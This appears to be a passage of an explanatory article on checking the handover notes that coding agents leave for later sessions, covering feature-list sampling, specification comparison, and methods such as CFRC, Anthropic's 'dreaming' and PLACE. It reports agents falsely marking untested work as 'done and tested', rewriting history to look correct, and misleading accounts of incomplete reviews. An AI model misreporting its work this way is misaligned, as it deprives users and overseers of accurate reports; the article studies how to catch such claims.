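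**The version history** takes less work to check. The commit message from session 12 doesn't help, because the same agent wrote it, but the commit changes only the server and not the page, which is a reason to doubt that users can search. If an entry names the version that the agent tested, a later session can also list the files that have changed since then. After the redesign in session 20, that list would show that search needs a new test. The history can't show that a feature works, because code can be present and still fail.

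A harness can do part of this comparison in advance. In the structured notes that KC and Budathoki gave to successor agents, a program used the logs to fill in the changed files, the latest test command and its result. A model wrote the remaining fields, such as what was still uncertain. For search, the program would have recorded a query to the server as the latest test, whatever the agent wrote about it.

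**Comparing the specification** with its first version finds nothing wrong in session 15, because the four steps for search are unchanged. If an agent had replaced those steps with a single server query, the comparison would reveal the change immediately, while the other checks could easily miss it. The comparison is hardly necessary if the harness write-protects the specification. It also can't find a mistake in the first version, so the agent should have the user's original request as well. KC and Budathoki included that request in every handover and told successors to treat it as the source of truth for requirements.

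**Treating statements as claims** matters most for notes that no feature test covers, such as the one about the PDF library, which a trial export with a different font would have disproved. In their prompt, KC and Budathoki describe handover notes as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth" and tell the successor to verify important claims against the repository. When they read through the takeovers, they still found successors that trusted a predecessor's interpretation and continued along an unproductive path.

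| Check | What it can find | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | Crashes, broken basic functions | Faults elsewhere in the program | Practitioners' reports |
| Repeated feature tests | False and outdated entries | Features not chosen, faults the test can't detect | Practitioners' reports |
| Version history and files | Missing code, changes made since a test | Code that exists but doesn't work | Part of the takeover experiments, but not tested separately |
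| Original specification | Deleted or weakened requirements | Mistakes in the original | Part of the takeover experiments, but not tested separately |
| Confirming claims | Wrong explanations and assumptions | Claims the agent doesn't think to question | Part of the takeover experiments, but not tested separately |

The practitioners' reports describe what developers do and why, but not how much it helps. ZenML notes that Anthropic published no bug rates for its harness and no figures on how much of a session setup takes. KC and Budathoki ran controlled experiments, but they told every successor to verify, including those that got only the code, so their results can't show how much the instruction contributed.

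### How many passed features to test

Suppose 10 of 200 entries marked as passing are false. If an agent tests $n$ of them at random, and each test is reliable, the chance that it finds no false entry is

$$P(\text{none found}) = \frac{\binom{190}{n}}{\binom{200}{n}}$$

The chance of finding no false entries is the number of samples that contain only true entries divided by the number of all possible samples. This chance is 5.2 percent with 50 tests and 4.9 percent with 51, so the agent needs 51 tests to have a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

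For a very long list with the same share of false entries, the formula is close to $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5 percent at 59 tests. The shorter list needs fewer tests because each true entry the agent confirms raises the share of false ones among the rest. The long list needs 74 tests if each test detects a false entry only 80 percent of the time.

| Entries tested, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one false entry | Average number found | Average number left |
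|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.15 | 9.85 |
| 20 | 66% | 1 | 9 |
| 51 | 95% | 2.55 | 7.45 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 5 | 5 |

An agent that finds one false entry may still have missed others. If ten of 200 entries are false, an average of more than seven remain undetected after 51 tests. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all ten, the agent would have to test 199 entries.

Testing a random sample is a good way to decide whether to trust a list, but it misses any false entries outside the sample. If 51 tests find no fault, the list probably has fewer than ten false entries. If they find several, the agent should stop relying on the `passes` field until someone has tested the rest.

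Random sampling is also a poor way to protect the next task. A random sample of 51 entries includes search only about a quarter of the time, even though the export feature in session 15 depends on it. The agent should first test the features its next task needs. For the export, it would test search and perhaps two or three other features, and the first step would have revealed the dead button. Even a task that depends on ten features needs only ten tests, about a fifth as many as the random sample.

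The feature list doesn't record which features depend on which, so the agent has to work this out. One simple method is to go, as a user would, to where the new feature will appear. If the agent had done this in session 15, it would have found that it couldn't open the search results page. This method can also uncover a prerequisite missing from the list.

### Correcting a false entry

Once the agent in session 15 has found the dead button, the best correction is to repair it. The agent sets `passes` to `false`, connects the button to the server, carries out all four steps and sets the field back to `true` with the new evidence. If it can't make the repair in this session, it should state plainly that search is still broken:

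```json
{
  "description": "Search past conversations",
  "passes": false,
  "found": "Session 15: clicking the search button does nothing",
  "correction": "Session 12 queried the server but did not test the page",
  "next": "Connect the button to the server, then run all four steps"
}
```

The agent should not simply delete the line "done and tested" from the progress file or remove the search entry from the list. That would leave the page broken and remove the only sign of the problem for later sessions. In the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, a truthful note about a mistake helped the next agent, while rewriting the history to look correct left it worse off than making no edit.

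The note should include the remedy as well as the fault, because flagging the fault alone had no detectable benefit in that research. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Lin and colleagues inserted diagnostic notes into agents' records. Agents corrected 78.7 percent of errors with a correct hint, 46.3 percent with a placebo note and 35.6 percent with no note. In a feature list, `passes: false` has some effect by itself because it returns the feature to the unfinished work, but the next agent would still have to find the cause.

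Deleting a failed attempt from an agent's history can also lead the agent to repeat it. Pakhomov and colleagues describe a study by Gumaan of very small models that had made a failing tool call. Of the versions of the history Gumaan tried, the one without the failed step led to the most repeats of the call and did not raise the success rate.

After a repair, the old claim is less useful and may mislead a reader who sees it beside the current status, so the agent can remove it from the feature list and leave only the current status and evidence. But the old commit message stays in the history, and later sessions read recent messages when they start. The agent should therefore mention the correction in the commit message for its repair.

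### Handover methods tested in experiments

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter handover. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model selects an invoice, the user confirms the choice, and the payment goes through. A second model then takes over. It must not pay again or switch to another invoice, and it can't report success because nobody has sent the receipt.

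Their method, Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion (CFRC), has four steps:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the harness lists what is fixed and what is still open. It uses the original request, the earlier actions, the current state and the receipts. The successor cannot change this list.
2. The successor plans all of the remaining work. If the system can make a copy of the environment, it tries out the plan there.
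3. A program checks that the plan covers every open item and doesn't repeat or undo anything fixed. It rejects a faulty plan before the successor has changed any live data.
4. The harness carries out the plan and accepts an item as finished only when a live receipt confirms it. Success in the copy doesn't count.

Deng and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version on five benchmarks in which agents use tools to change data. In every version, GPT-5.5 took over from the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini at the same points.

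| Handover | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Successor simply takes over | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the list of fixed and open work | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the list and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the list, a complete plan and both kinds of check | 70.8% | $38.80 |

These are averages over five full runs. The complete method scored about as well as GPT-5.5 working alone from the start (69.6 percent) and cost much less. The successor apparently needed much less exploration because it knew exactly what was left. Of the 43 plans that the program rejected, 25 left out an open item.

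The list of open work can itself be incomplete. In an audit of 50 episodes, it contained 62 of the 68 changes that the tasks required. The requests implied the other six changes without naming what to update. Later checks stopped four of these cases, but two episodes ended in a false completion because of an omission.

CFRC also accepts earlier progress based on receipts, without testing it again. A payment receipt is good evidence that a payment took place, but the receipt for changing `passes` to `true` shows only that the agent saved the file. If a harness counted that as finished work, CFRC would protect the false entry about search as part of the fixed progress. The method suits tasks whose tools confirm the result that matters, so a coding project would need real test results as receipts.

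KC and Budathoki's takeovers are closer to ordinary coding. Besides reducing the number of actions, notes or logs cut the text successors had to process by 42 to 63 percent. The median Qwen successor read 1.63 million tokens with the code alone and 602,000 with a written summary. These figures don't include the tokens used to write the notes. The effect on success was less certain, since only one of the three successor models solved significantly more tasks with written notes than with the code alone.

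The content of the notes mattered in individual cases. In one case, only the successor with structured notes solved the task, and those notes included the name of the relevant test and what the predecessor was unsure about. In another, the structured notes left the test status unclear, and the successor using them failed while others with a summary or the full log succeeded.

### Reviewing memory between sessions

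A harness can also check the notes while no agent is working on the task. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature for its hosted agents called "dreaming", which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a scheduled review of earlier sessions and stored memories. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, a dream reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 sessions. It then writes a reorganized store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value.

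By default, a dream leaves the original store unchanged, so a user can compare the two stores and discard the new one. Anthropic also offers an option to overwrite the original. A dream takes minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts.

Dreaming compares notes with transcripts and with other notes. This could help with both errors in the chat application, since the transcripts show that session 12 never tested the page and still contain the error message about the font. But the documentation doesn't describe running the program as part of dreaming, so dreaming couldn't confirm that the button doesn't work or that another font does.

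Keeping the latest value is also risky when the latest entry is a rewritten guess, such as the rule to export Chinese conversations as plain text. Anthropic's sample instructions tell a dream to ignore one-off debugging notes, which might well include the font error. If a user knows that an entry is false, asking the dream to change that sentence will generally have no effect, so the user has to edit the store directly.

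There is little evidence of the benefit. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses agents for legal work, but it gives neither the rates nor the test method.

### Rules on which notes an agent may read

Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026), in *Memory, Know Your Place*, propose controlling both what enters an agent's memory and what comes out. Their system, PLACE, receives a trusted description of each change, such as a user's new flight time. It works out what the memory should now contain, writes it and reads the store back to verify the result. When a question arrives, a second set of rules decides which entries the model may see:

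$$Q_t = \{m \in R_t \mid E(m,q_t,\tau_t)=1\}$$

Here $R_t$ is the set of stored entries, $q_t$ is the question and $\tau_t$ is a trusted interpretation of the question. The rule $E$ gives 1 if an entry concerns the right subject and is still valid for the question. Only the entries that get a 1, the set $Q_t$, reach the model, so the old flight time would be left out.

Hu and colleagues added PLACE to mem0 and tested it with two small Qwen2.5 models on one history of 302 turns. At 105 points, they scored how well the stored facts matched the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose from 0.49 to 1 with the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.41 to 1 with the 3-billion-parameter model. These gains are less impressive because PLACE received a correct description of every change and did not have to extract it from the conversation.

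When the memory was correct but the reading rules were off, irrelevant history changed 12.5 percent of the larger model's answers and 8.3 percent of the smaller one's. With the rules on, it changed none, but accuracy did not improve consistently. The accuracy score fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for the larger model and rose from 0.62 to 0.65 for the smaller one.

PLACE compares the memory with trusted events, so its value depends on which events the harness treats as trusted. If the harness treated the agent's false report that search was finished as trusted, PLACE would store the false entry and confirm that the entry was stored correctly.

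| Method | What it checks against | The dead search button | The note about the PDF library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the program | The actual state | Finds it | Disproves it if the agent tries another font |
| CFRC | Receipts and the current state | Misses it if the harness accepts the entry as progress | Doesn't test it |
| Dreaming | Transcripts and other notes | May notice that nobody tested the page | May recover the original error message |
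| PLACE | Trusted events and stored entries | Misses it if the harness trusts the agent's claim | Can hide it once a trusted correction replaces it |

Dreaming and PLACE can reduce contradictions and outdated entries between sessions, so the agent has less to sort out when it resumes. It still needs to test whatever the next task depends on.

### The case against heavy checking

Checks take time and tokens that the agent could spend on new features. If a browser test takes two minutes, 51 tests take an hour and 42 minutes, which would be hard to justify every session for a project that adds eight features in each. Running only three tests of what the next feature depends on would take six minutes. If the tests are scripts, the harness can run them all without using the model, so running only a sample is mainly useful for tests that need an agent to operate the program and judge what it sees.

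An agent that needlessly doubts finished work can also break it. At 61 of KC and Budathoki's handover points, the code already solved the task, and the successor agent only had to leave it working. Successors given only the code ended with a failing solution in 5 to 23 percent of these cases, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 8 percent for those that also had written notes. Accurate notes seem to have helped the agents recognize finished work.

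An agent should therefore not assume that an unverified entry is false and redo the work. Some agents did this on AppWorld after false failure receipts. If the agent in session 15 has reason to doubt that search works, it should click the button before it rewrites any code. CFRC's checks made few mistakes of this kind, with 2 unnecessary rejections out of 43 in the audit.

Stronger models may need fewer checks. Anthropic warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. It has already dropped parts of the 2025 harness for this reason. But the evidence on false reports is less encouraging than the progress in coding, since recent models still gave misleading accounts of most of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Later changes can also break a feature that an agent tested and reported on honestly.

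A developer can decide how much to test at the start of each session by recording how often the opening tests find a fault in that project. If a random sample of 51 finds no faults, the next large sample can wait until a major redesign or a release. The smoke test and a short trial of what the next feature needs are quick enough to run in every session.
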